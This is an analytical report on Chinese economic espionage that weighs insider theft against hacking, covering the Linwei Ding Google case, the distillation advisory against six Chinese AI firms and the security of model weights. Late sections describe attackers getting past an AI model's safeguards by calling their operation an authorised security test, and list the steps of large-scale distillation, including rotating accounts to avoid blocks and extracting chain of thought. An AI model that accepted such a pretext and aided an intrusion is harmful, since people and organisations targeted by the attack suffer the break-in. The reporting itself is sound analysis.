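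Hacking probably leads by number of victim companies, even if insiders commit more of the individual thefts. At the low end of the range, hackers would still be responsible for more victim companies than insiders if their average campaign reached at least four. APT10's first campaign took data from at least 15 companies, and the Jiangsu indictment lists 13 victims, but Boyusec's hackers broke into only three. The average in the public record is probably too high because large campaigns attract the most attention, but an average of four is a low threshold.

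## What each method takes and how much harm it does

One stolen design that a rival uses can hurt a company more than thousands of stolen files that nobody opens. Counting thefts or victims therefore can't show which method does more harm.

Two economists, Andrew Kao of Harvard and Karthik Tadepalli of the University of California, Berkeley, have made the fullest attempt to measure the harm. They estimate that successful espionage cuts a company's revenue by about 40% within five years. But they published no separate figures for hackers and insiders, so any comparison of the two must rely on individual cases and on research into how useful stolen information is.

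### How Kao and Tadepalli built their dataset

In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) combined prosecutions under the Economic Espionage Act with publicly disclosed intrusions. They searched court records, news articles and security firms' websites, and checked roughly 3,000 Justice Department web pages by hand. They also used existing lists, including CSIS's and Kim's, so their data overlap with the counts on both sides of the argument about method.

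Of the 164 documented attempts at economic espionage between 1995 and 2024, 129 (79%) had a link to China. The information reached its intended recipient in 126 of the 164. The other 38 failed, usually because someone caught the thief in time. David Lee, a technical director at the paint maker Valspar, downloaded secrets to a thumb drive after accepting a job in Shanghai with Nippon Paint, but the authorities arrested him before he could deliver them.

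Kao and Tadepalli left out thefts of only customer data, which excludes many of the hacks in the CSIS survey. They also left out forced technology transfer, in which China makes a foreign company share its technology in return for access to its market. They did include thefts of confidential business information. For example, Janice Capener, who ran operations at a Chinese plant of the sprinkler maker Orbit Irrigation, gave Orbit's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit.

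The economists could name the victims in 130 incidents, which involved 142 companies. Of these companies, 108 had been listed on a stock exchange at some point or belonged to a listed company, so their accounts were public. More than half of the victims were among the three largest listed companies in their industry. The results therefore describe big, established companies and provide little evidence about start-ups.

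### What happened to the victims

The economists used an event study, which tracked companies before and after the year the espionage began. They compared each victim's revenue with that of other companies in the same industry in the same year, so a slump across the chip industry would not count as harm from espionage. They also allowed for lasting differences between companies, such as size.

Before the espionage, victims and their competitors had followed similar paths. Within five years of its start, the victims' revenue was about 40% lower than the comparison implied. Their spending on research and development (R&D) fell by a similar amount, but more gradually. These falls are relative to similar competitors, so if a victim's revenue stayed at $100 million while theirs grew from $100 million to $167 million, that would count as a 40% fall.

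The failed attempts provide a useful check. If spies simply chose companies that were about to decline, the targets of failed attempts should have declined too. Converted to percentages, the average changes after each kind of attempt were:

| Outcome | After successful espionage | After a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | −24% | −5% |
| R&D spending | −16% | 0% |
| Total assets | −15% | −2% |
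| Intangible assets, such as patents | −31% | −4% |

The averages are smaller than 40% because they include the first years, before most of the harm appeared.

This is good evidence that stolen secrets hurt companies, but it is less decisive than it looks. Kao and Tadepalli report that if success made no difference, a revenue gap this large would arise by chance only 0.3% of the time. The margins of error in their table would put that chance at about 11% if the two estimates were independent, so the 0.3% figure requires the estimates to be closely correlated. The gap in R&D could easily be due to chance. Kao and Tadepalli also acknowledge that a company with weak security might be both easier to steal from and more likely to decline for other reasons.

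The losses were concentrated in cases where the victim had claimed high damages, and were worst in industries that spend relatively little on R&D. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that a stolen technology matters less in a fast-moving industry, where it would soon become obsolete anyway. They concede that companies in low-R&D industries may instead be less able to invent a replacement.

Victims also became 20–30% less likely to file any patents in a given year. Yet they did not hire fewer Chinese science graduates or pull out of China, and their executives hardly mentioned the espionage to investors. The economists could not see whether companies had tightened their internal access controls, which would be the most direct response to either method.

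### American exports

Kao and Tadepalli also looked at whole industries, using only the cases linked to China. They found that American exports of an industry's products were about 40% lower ten years after the first successful theft in that industry. In their December 2025 draft, the figure was 60%. A change that large in less than three months is a reason to treat both numbers as provisional.

Chinese exports of the same products fell at first and then recovered, with no net gain. World exports fell by about 10%, which suggests sales did not simply move from America to other exporters.

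China may still have gained from the thefts, because export figures leave out what Chinese companies sell at home, where a stolen design can replace an imported product. Sinovel ran AMSC's stolen software in wind turbines in China. The comparison with failed attempts is also less reliable here, because Chinese exports rose in industries where the espionage had failed, and successful thefts had also occurred in about a third of the product categories in that comparison.

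### Larger and smaller estimates

Other researchers have reached very different conclusions about the harm. The Belfer Center's *Confronting China's Efforts to Steal Defense Information* estimates that Chinese hacking of American defence research alone causes losses of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Totals like this are hard to interpret because the owner of a copied file still has the original. The harm depends on what the thief does with the copy, and it may be much less than the cost of the research.

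At the other extreme, *Surprisingly Small* (Searle and Vivian, 2021) found little effect on the performance of listed companies that appeared as victims in US criminal cases over trade secrets.

Timing may explain part of the disagreement with Kao and Tadepalli, who found that a victim's share value fell by about 4% in the week after the espionage became public. Share value fell by 20–30% in the two years after the espionage began, when the public typically did not yet know about it. A study of reactions to public announcements would therefore miss most of the loss.

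But a fall that early is surprising. Lyons (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that it can take years to turn stolen technology into a product, and years more before the victim loses contracts to it. If that is typical, a large loss of value within two years may partly reflect problems the company already had.

### No published comparison of the two methods

Kao and Tadepalli recorded whether each incident was mainly "cyber" and showed this by colour on a timeline, but they gave no count of either kind and no separate estimate of the harm each did. They called employees "the key vector for espionage" without giving a percentage. ITIF's claim that insiders do the most damage therefore remains untested.

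Splitting the existing data by method would help, but it would probably exaggerate the harm from insiders. Companies often discover an insider theft when a competitor's product turns out to contain their technology, as AMSC and Avago did. An insider who takes something useless may never attract attention, but a security firm can detect an intrusion whether or not anyone uses the files. A larger share of known insider thefts than of known intrusions would therefore be harmful, even if the two methods were equally damaging on average.

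### Ten thousand documents and fifty terabytes

Hackers can steal more data than insiders. APT10 took hundreds of gigabytes from many organisations without needing to recruit anyone inside them. Insiders have the advantage of knowing which files matter and being able to explain how to use them.

An outside expert can also choose the right files, as Su Bin did for military hackers. Unwritten knowledge is harder to steal from a distance. An engineer may know which step in a process usually fails, or why the team abandoned an earlier design, without ever having written it down.

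The Motorola case is an insider theft in which both the volume and the use of the stolen material are known. Engineers whom Hytera had recruited from Motorola took more than 10,000 technical documents. Hytera then had both the files and people who had worked with them, and it used Motorola's code so directly that it copied the errors.

No hacking case discussed here is as well documented from theft to product. The closest is the theft of data on American military aircraft. Starting in late 2006, intruders took huge amounts of design information about the F-35 fighter, and the evidence pointed to China's military, according to The World's *A huge intelligence screw-up turned the government and private companies into cyberwarfare* (2014).

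In *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer?* (The Washington Post, 2019), the security researchers Andrea and Mauro Gilli cited claims that over 15 years China had stolen more than 50 terabytes of data on stealth fighters, radars, missiles and engines. Yet in March 2019 China still could not make reliable, powerful engines for its most advanced fighters, and one engine had exploded during a ground test.

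The amount of data stolen is a poor guide to how useful it is. If each Motorola document averaged one megabyte, Hytera's engineers took about 10 gigabytes, or one five-thousandth of the reported aircraft data. Their theft still led to a working product, while the aircraft data had not solved the engine problem.

The two cases don't show that insiders are more useful than hackers, though, because a fighter engine is much harder to copy than a radio, whoever supplies the documents. The 50 terabytes is also a reported estimate rather than a court finding, and the data may have helped with other parts of the aircraft.

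### Why blueprints may not be enough

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that stolen designs are worth less than they used to be because weapons have become so complex. The more parts a weapon has, the more ways they can fail to work together. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 used about 1,000 lines of code, while the F-35 had 5.6 million by 2015.

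To use stolen plans, a country needs laboratories, test sites and experienced specialists. It also needs know-how that the plans leave out, which is increasingly unwritten and divided among the members of a large organisation.

Gilli and Gilli contrast China's difficulty copying the American F-22 with Imperial Germany's success in catching up with Britain's Dreadnought battleships before the First World War. Japan had similar success. In 1905 its navy consisted mostly of British-made warships, but by 1912–13 it had commissioned two of its own that were faster and heavier than their British counterparts.

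Even the original owner can lose the know-how. When the US Navy began refurbishing nuclear warheads in the 1990s, it could not reproduce a 1980s material code-named Fogbank. The people who had made it had retired or moved on without leaving adequate records. Recreating it took more than a decade and $69 million.

Fogbank shows why hiring the right person can be more useful than copying every available file. But Gilli and Gilli's argument also implies that if hundreds of people each understand one part of an engine, a single recruit cannot bring the whole process to China.

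### When stolen information does help

The best evidence that stolen information matters comes from East Germany. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) examines what East German informants in the West reported between 1970 and 1989. It estimates that without the espionage, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity (how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital) would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. If East Germany was half as productive as West Germany, for example, it would have been only 43% as productive without the espionage.

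The informants were in the West, so East German industry apparently gained from their information without hiring the people who understood it best. Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality pieces of information, which again suggests that the quality of what is taken matters more than the quantity. The study covers only human informants, so it does not show whether hackers could have found the same pieces.

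The gains were largest in industries where East Germany had already nearly caught up with the West. That fits Gilli and Gilli's view that theft helps most when a country has only a few problems left to solve. They note that engineers on the F-117 stealth aircraft estimated that the last 10% of the work accounted for 40% of the cost. Stolen information about a single material could be decisive at that stage.

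A copy also doesn't have to match the original to do harm. In USCC's *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, a witness told the commission, which advises Congress, that most Chinese weapons were still worse than the best Western ones but were good enough for many buyers and much cheaper. The witness credited espionage for part of the weapons' improvement, along with better manufacturing and investment in research.

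Some stolen information is useful even if the thief never copies the product. According to Warrior Maven, Dan Coats, then US director of national intelligence, said the theft of data on the F-35 and other aircraft helped adversaries develop countermeasures as well as cheaper weapons of their own. An air force that learns how a fighter avoids radar may be able to detect that fighter long before it can build one.

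The value of unwritten know-how therefore depends on what the thief takes. Someone who steals an engine drawing still has to work out how to manufacture the engine, which takes a long time, and an experienced insider can help with part of that work. But Orbit's competitor could use Orbit's prices immediately, and Sinovel could run AMSC's code. A hacker who obtained the same information in usable form could have done much the same damage.

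## What has been taken from AI companies so far

AI companies hold both designs that take skill to use and files that work at once. In the best-documented theft from an AI company, the Google engineer Linwei Ding took designs. The largest accusation, made by US agencies, is that six Chinese companies copied the abilities of American AI models by sending them millions of requests, which required neither an insider nor a break-in. The security firm Proofpoint has described a China-aligned hacking group interested in AI, but the group targeted policy experts rather than an AI company's technology.

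### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI data centres. Training a large model takes thousands of chips, and part of his job was "clustering", the networking that lets the chips work together on one task. His work gave him access to internal documents on Google's own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units, and on the Nvidia chips Google also uses.

According to The Wire China's coverage of his trial, Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's intranet into the Notes app on his work laptop. On 21 May 2022 he turned 129 of these notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Over the next two months he brought the total to nearly 600.

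By April 2023 he had uploaded 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents, totaling 2,425 pages, contained trade secrets. This is why some accounts of the case mention 14,000 stolen pages and others about 2,000.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the secrets fell into seven categories, covering the design of the chips, the software that lets chips communicate, the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer, and a custom network card. All of the secrets concerned the machines that train and run Google's models, not the models themselves.

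His lawyers told the jury that the notes were personal and meant to help him remember his work. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the files to anyone.

### Two ventures in Beijing

Ding had been in touch with a recruiter in China since August 2020, and by early 2022 the recruiter had introduced him to six companies without success. One of them worried that Google's systems were so specific to Google that Google employees might struggle elsewhere. Gilli and Gilli describe the same obstacle for weapons.

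The seventh introduction was to Yuan Ye, chairman of a Beijing data security start-up called Rongshu Lianzhi, who spoke to Ding in May 2022, the month of the first uploads, and offered him the post of chief technology officer in June. In August Yuan asked him to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's intranet, and asked whether any of it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but that knowledge was not confidential once someone had left the job. That is roughly how trade secret law works, although it can also protect memorised secrets. But Ding was still working for Google and had already uploaded hundreds of documents.

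After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, the two men planned a supercomputer for training large language models and sought $5 million to $8 million in investment. They met with three well-known investment firms, none of which invested. One wanted more detail on how the system would work. Ding left Rongshu in April 2023, the same month his uploads ended.

Ding then started his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that gives start-ups money and training. Prosecutors said he deceived MiraclePlus as well as Google. He sent it a video of himself presenting technology that Google had built. He also listed a Google vice president he had never met as a reference, with an email address that Ding controlled. When MiraclePlus asked to speak to the vice president, Ding downloaded a program that disguises voices. It is unclear whether the call took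 place, but MiraclePlus admitted him and later took 7% of the company.

That autumn Ding also approached the Chinese state. He met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and told MiraclePlus's founder that the group would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan on certain conditions. He also met officials of a government-backed technology zone in Chongqing. In an application to a Shanghai talent programme, he promised to help China reach an international level of computing power. His slides at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing in November included an offer to "replicate and upgrade" the computing platform that he said his team had developed at Google.

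### How Google found out

In early December 2023, Google's security staff noticed that Ding had uploaded 66 files, a small part of what he had copied. Some contained information about employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to change jobs and recruit colleagues.

An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding by video on 8 December. Ding was in China at the time and denied having another job. Fuller had him sign a statement that he had deleted any confidential files, then closed the case. Xiaorong You, the Coca-Cola chemist, had signed a similar statement and then continued copying confidential material.

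Three weeks later Google received a tip about Ding's activities in Beijing. Investigators went through his laptop's activity logs, found hundreds of uploads, and told the FBI within days. Agents broke down his door on 6 January 2024.

Google could therefore reconstruct the whole theft from its own records, but only after someone told it where to look. It did not notice the first uploads for a year and a half. Eftimiades, who has collected about 900 Chinese espionage cases, told The Wire China that Ding advertised the technology more blatantly than other thieves. An engineer who copied the same files and quietly joined a Chinese company might never have appeared in the public record.

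### The verdict and the acquittal

Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they added three more theft counts, one for each remaining category of secret, and seven counts of economic espionage. On 29 January 2026, after an 11-day trial and three hours of deliberation, a jury convicted him on all 14 counts (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges.

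Ding's lawyers asked Judge Vince Chhabria to overturn the verdict, and the argument was mainly about timing. Ding uploaded the files between May 2022 and April 2023, but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from September 2023 onwards. In May 2026, Chhabria said it was "too great a leap" to infer from the later meetings what Ding had intended when he uploaded the files, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

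Prosecutors answered that Ding might have planned to work with the state from the start. They also said he had downloaded the files again in December 2023, from his cloud account to his own computer. By then he had met Lingang and the Chongqing officials, so if the download was a theft, it happened when he did hope to work with the state. But Chhabria doubted that anyone could steal the same files twice. He also told prosecutors in June that they had never presented the download to the jury as a theft, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*.

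On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. He wrote that no evidence at trial tied Ding's colleagues in China to the government or showed that Ding meant to give officials any secrets. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as writing that by late 2023 Ding had merely "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Chhabria upheld the seven theft counts. He had already found overwhelming evidence that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan.

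The ruling leaves the facts of the copying untouched, but a dataset could include or exclude the case depending on what it counts and when its compiler last checked:

| What the dataset counts | March 2024 | February 2025 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People charged with trade secret theft | Included | Included | Included | Included |
| People charged with economic espionage | Left out | Included | Included | Included |
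| Trade secret theft convictions | Left out | Left out | Included | Included |
| Economic espionage convictions | Left out | Left out | Included | Left out |

Kim's method, which records who stood to gain, would count Ding as stealing for China throughout, because Zhisuan is a Chinese company, and he would be an insider throughout in a dataset sorted by method of theft.

### The sentence and the sanctions

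On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

The sentence is much shorter than the ten-year maximum for each count, but longer than the federal sentencing guidelines advised. They recommended zero to six months, which Chhabria thought too little for so serious a crime (Rosen 2026, *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*, citing Bloomberg Law). For theft, the guidelines depend heavily on the victim's loss, so the low range suggests that prosecutors could not prove much financial harm to Google.

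The case could change category again because Ding is appealing his conviction and the Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (ABC News, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026).

On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus, two of MiraclePlus's investment funds, and a partnership that one of the funds owns. The sanctions bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the entities' shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

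The State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023 and lets the government penalise foreign companies that took part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets, without having to persuade a jury. The department accused Zhisuan of knowingly engaging in or benefiting from a theft on or after 5 January 2023. Ding had uploaded nearly half of the documents before that date. He did not incorporate Zhisuan until October 2023, six months after the last upload, so the accusation presumably rests mainly on the company having benefited from the theft. MiraclePlus's position is stranger, because prosecutors had described it as one of the parties Ding deceived.

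China's commerce ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures". It said China's progress in AI came from long-term research and investment and had nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

### Hackers who posed as an Anthropic employee

On 1 October 2026, Proofpoint published findings about a group it calls TA419, which it linked to China through the group's malware, servers and choice of targets. *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the findings from Reuters and CNN reports.

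In February the hackers posed as a senior employee of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and emailed an AI policy analyst at an American think tank to ask for feedback on the military use of Claude. From July they also posed as Lynne Parker, a former White House technology official, and Caroline Crebo-Rediker, a former State Department economist. They invited experts to join a fake AI policy panel or to help with a Senate report on export controls. In later emails they sent malicious files or tried to get the recipients' passwords.

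The group approached fewer than ten people. Reuters identified one as Alex Engler, a former White House official. Proofpoint concluded that the hackers wanted to learn how the United States makes AI policy rather than steal technology. China has repeatedly denied American accusations of hacking.

In this case the hackers used Anthropic's name as a disguise, which did not require entering the company's network. Incident lists such as the CSIS survey could reasonably include the campaign as Chinese hacking related to AI. But the strict criteria used to recount the 2018 entries would exclude it, because the hackers were not targeting a company's technical or business information.

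The intrusion that Google announced in January 2010 happened years before the company built the chips and models that make it a target today, so it is weak evidence of how people steal AI technology now.

### Copying a model by asking it questions

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many prompts, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Many laboratories do this with their own models, for instance to make a small, cheap version of a large one. American AI companies generally forbid customers to distill their models to build a competitor.

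In September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Since at least late 2024, the companies had extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) in millions of exchanges with models including Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the agencies' *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026).

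| Chinese company | Period given | American models |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT |

The advisory describes roughly the following method:

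1. **Getting access.** American companies restrict the use of their models in China. The Chinese companies went through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers.
2. **Choosing what to copy.** They aimed their prompts at particular skills, such as software engineering, mathematics or legal work. Some tried to extract a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, which shows how to solve a problem as well as what the solution is.
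3. **Avoiding blocks.** They spread requests over many accounts and providers, and when one route closed, their software switched to another.
4. **Checking the answers.** An American company that suspects distillation can deliberately make its answers slightly worse, so the Chinese companies tested the quality of what they received.
5. **Training.** They then used the answers to train their own models. The agencies say Moonshot trained its Kimi-K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5.

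### How strong is the accusation?

The advisory names specific companies and models, and the agencies that issued it can draw on both secret intelligence and the American companies' own logs. But its entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills without describing the evidence.

Some of the dates also look wrong. The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek had released R1 and V3 by January 2025, while GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates of R1 and V3, but DeepSeek still could not have distilled GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025.

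The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to download. Training on that model's outputs is different from disguising an account to get access to Claude.

The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation that it is the core of these companies' AI development rather than a supplement to it. Scale alone is weak support. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, perhaps a hundred times as much text as Ding's 14,000 pages would hold at 500 words each, but developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion would be well under 1% of the total. Their value depends on where the companies used them. Much of the copying that the advisory describes was for the later stages of training, when a developer teaches a model particular skills and a small set of good examples can make a large difference. Distillation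 therefore plausibly saved these companies a lot of time and money, but the volume does not show how much of their success it explains.

MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software work, and gave it instructions meant to make it treat itself as a MiniMax product. This broke Anthropic's rules, but it was not distillation, which is training a rival model on a supplier's outputs.

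### Why distillation is neither insider theft nor an ordinary intrusion

The Chinese companies sent prompts to a service built to answer them and received its responses, so they did not need help from an employee of an American AI company or have to break into a private part of the network. The company that owns the model still has it, and the company copying it never sees its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

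The advisory does say that the companies gained "unauthorized access", the usual definition of hacking, but it uses the phrase to mean that they evaded regional restrictions and broke the terms of use. The closest earlier case is Yi-Chi Shih's, in which an associate posed as a customer to get into a chip company's web portal. The recount of the 2018 entries classed that case as hacking. Someone compiling a dataset could argue that a Chinese developer's use of a false account is hacking too.

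The difference is what the account gave access to. An American AI company sells its model's answers to millions of customers, and the Chinese companies obtained the same kind of answers under false pretences and in very large numbers. The category "outsider without intrusion" fits better. It also includes the men who dug up seed from American companies' fields, although they trespassed to get something that was not for sale.

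It is also doubtful whether distillation is economic espionage in the sense used for the other cases, which requires secret information. An answer that any subscriber can read is hard to call a trade secret. A hidden chain of thought could more plausibly be one, since a company may take real measures to conceal it. The agencies wrote only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, not that it ordered them. The Ding ruling shows how much proof an American court may demand before it accepts that a theft was meant to benefit the Chinese government.

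The commerce ministry's October statement was a reply to the Ding sanctions, not the advisory, but its claim that Chinese AI is based on independent innovation contradicts both.

### Model weights

None of these cases involves stolen weights. Ding took information about the machines that train and run models, the hackers in Proofpoint's report wanted policy experts' emails, and the six companies collected AI models' answers. Ding would still have had to build a supercomputer, and the six companies still had to train their own models. Someone who obtained a weights file, however, could run the model as soon as they had enough chips.

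That is poor evidence that no one has taken any weights. A developer that lost its weights would have at least as much reason to keep quiet as the manufacturers in earlier cases, and an intruder who only ran the model in private would leave no product for the victim to recognise. Distillation is easier to notice because every request passes through systems that the American companies or their resellers operate. For example, the agencies advise them to look for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage.

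### Too few cases for a percentage

There are so few cases that the share involving insiders depends almost entirely on how a researcher counts the distillation campaigns. The table compares those campaigns with Ding's case and leaves out Proofpoint's case because its targets were not AI companies.

| How the researcher counts distillation | Insider thefts | Distillation | Insider share |
|---|---|---|---|
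| Not counted, because it is neither method | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| One advisory | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Each Chinese company | 1 | 6 | 14% |
| Each pairing of a Chinese company with an American one | 1 | 16 | 6% |

The definition of an AI company matters just as much. Weibao Wang and Xiaolang Zhang were engineers on Apple's self-driving car project, which relied on AI. Adding them would raise the insider share in the third row from 14% to 33%.

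## How far the historical mix applies to AI companies

Past cases can show how people will steal from AI companies only if the thefts are alike, so the answer depends on which cases we choose. In 2024 Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department AI official, suspected that the chip industry's previous five years showed what AI would face over the next five, according to OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*. That comparison suggests a larger role for insiders, because the CSIS list has at least four entries on thefts of chip or chipmaking secrets between 2006 and 2012, and none mentions hackers. Defence contractors appear in the list mostly as victims of hacking, so a comparison with them would suggest a larger role for intrusions.

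Recent writers disagree in a similar way. Experts consulted by the research organisation RAND put human methods first. Kang Lee of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that AI is making Chinese hacking more frequent and harder to trace. The US agencies' advisory on distillation implies that Chinese companies can get much of what they want without an insider or a break-in. Each position fits a different target, so they conflict less than they seem to.

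### Chip designs, training code and research ideas

The insider record best fits the secrets of how to design and train a model. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April 2026 that these secrets often amount to a few sentences (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). She said they frequently move between companies and countries in the heads of researchers who change jobs.

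*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) reports on RAND's consultation with 20 experts, held around a workshop in May 2025. The participants consistently named human intelligence as the most serious threat to research ideas, but they used the term broadly, to cover bribery, extortion, seduction and planted job candidates as well as employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference. The ranking is therefore better evidence that secrets leak through people than that employees will steal them.

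Participants also said that an important idea could leak through an overheard phone call. In September 2026, someone apparently tried to record conversations at OpenAI. Staff found an audio recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors accused Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi national, of planting it, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). They charged him with trying to intercept conversations, not with espionage, and have not said whom he meant to help. He was not authorized to attend meetings in that room, but his job gave him access to the building, so this would count as an insider case. A recorder like this could capture research ideas, though not model weights.

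Hackers can steal this kind of information too. ITIF notes that the intruders who broke into Google before 2010 took some of its source code. In 2023 an attacker broke into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took details of how the company develops its technology. Toner did not link that attack to China, but it shows that a hacker can copy from chat messages the same short ideas that an insider could memorize. The record of insider theft is therefore a good guide to the risk for chip designs, because a thief needs help to use them, but only a moderately good guide for code and ideas.

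### Model weights

Weights look more like the bulk data that hackers have taken, because a thief can use them without help from the people who made them. Toner puts a leading model's weights at several terabytes, less than the 10 to 20 terabytes that CSIS says Chinese hackers downloaded from a Pentagon network in 2006. In spring 2026 hackers took four terabytes from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies, though Toner did not attribute that theft to China.

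The comparison is weaker if an AI company guards its weights more closely than those victims guarded their data. AMSC's wind turbine software may then be the better match, since AMSC kept it off the internet and Sinovel got it by paying an employee. The better a company isolates its weights, the more a thief needs an insider. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, similarly says that an insider can steal weights without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need.

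Neither comparison can be checked against a known theft of model weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed public case as of December 2025, though it cites research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers.

Experts' priorities do not settle how far the historical mix of insiders and hacking applies to AI companies. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts where progress would matter most. The top ten answers included two hardware protections for weights and similar assets, but not staff vetting. However, such hardware could stop an insider as well as a hacker. In addition, three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security assessments to AI laboratories.

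### Model abilities

Almost nothing in the historical record resembles distillation. The nearest cases are those of Yi-Chi Shih and the seed thieves, and two cases are too few to estimate a percentage. The scale is also new. Toner told the senators that Anthropic had attributed more than 16 million interactions, made through over 24,000 accounts, to three Chinese companies. That averages about 670 interactions per account, which a busy customer could easily match.

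If distillation is the core of the six Chinese companies' AI development, as the agencies' advisory claimed, those companies have less reason to bribe or hack anyone. Toner doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese developers keep up. A developer that distills still needs good training methods, so distillation could make stolen research ideas more valuable.

Outsiders also cannot distill a model that a company keeps for its own staff. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) describes such internal models as high-value targets for theft. Distillation probably reduces demand for weights most when the model is already on sale. If it replaced the same share of insider thefts and intrusions, there would be fewer of both, but their ratio would stay the same.

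### What AI does for hackers

The argument that intrusions will become more common rests mainly on attacks from summer 2026. *Dark models* (Lee, 2026) describes an attack on Taiwan's government that the Israeli security firm Dream called nearly autonomous. Over four days in July, up to eight AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers got around the AI model's safeguards by telling it that the operation was an authorised security test. Lee also cites the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-linked groups more than double their attacks after adopting DeepSeek and other open models.

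These cases are good evidence that AI lets hackers attack more often. They are weaker evidence about AI companies, since personnel records on a government network are probably easier to reach than a closely guarded weights file. TeamT5 also counted attacks rather than thefts, so thefts may not have doubled. But *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, reports that attackers linked to China and three other countries have used AI agents at every stage of an attack, from scouting a target to taking its data.

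Much depends on whom AI helps most. China's best hackers were already capable, so AI may add more to the abilities of weaker groups. Banerjee (*Dave Banerjee's Shortform*) suggests that weak groups could steal weights only if AI strongly favoured attackers over defenders, and regards states as the greater danger anyway. Defenders also use AI. According to Tucker (2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*), OpenAI used its own models to work out where a hidden recorder had come from and who had planted it. A dishonest employee could also do more damage with access to a powerful internal model.

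Even so, AI probably shifts the odds towards intrusion. RAND held its workshop more than a year before the attacks Lee describes, so its experts could not have considered them. The shift may be hard to see in public records. According to Lee, the makers of Chinese models do not report criminal use of them, so investigators lose a source of evidence when hackers switch to those models.

### Staff, pay, monitoring and Beijing's priorities

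AI companies differ from earlier victims in other ways too.

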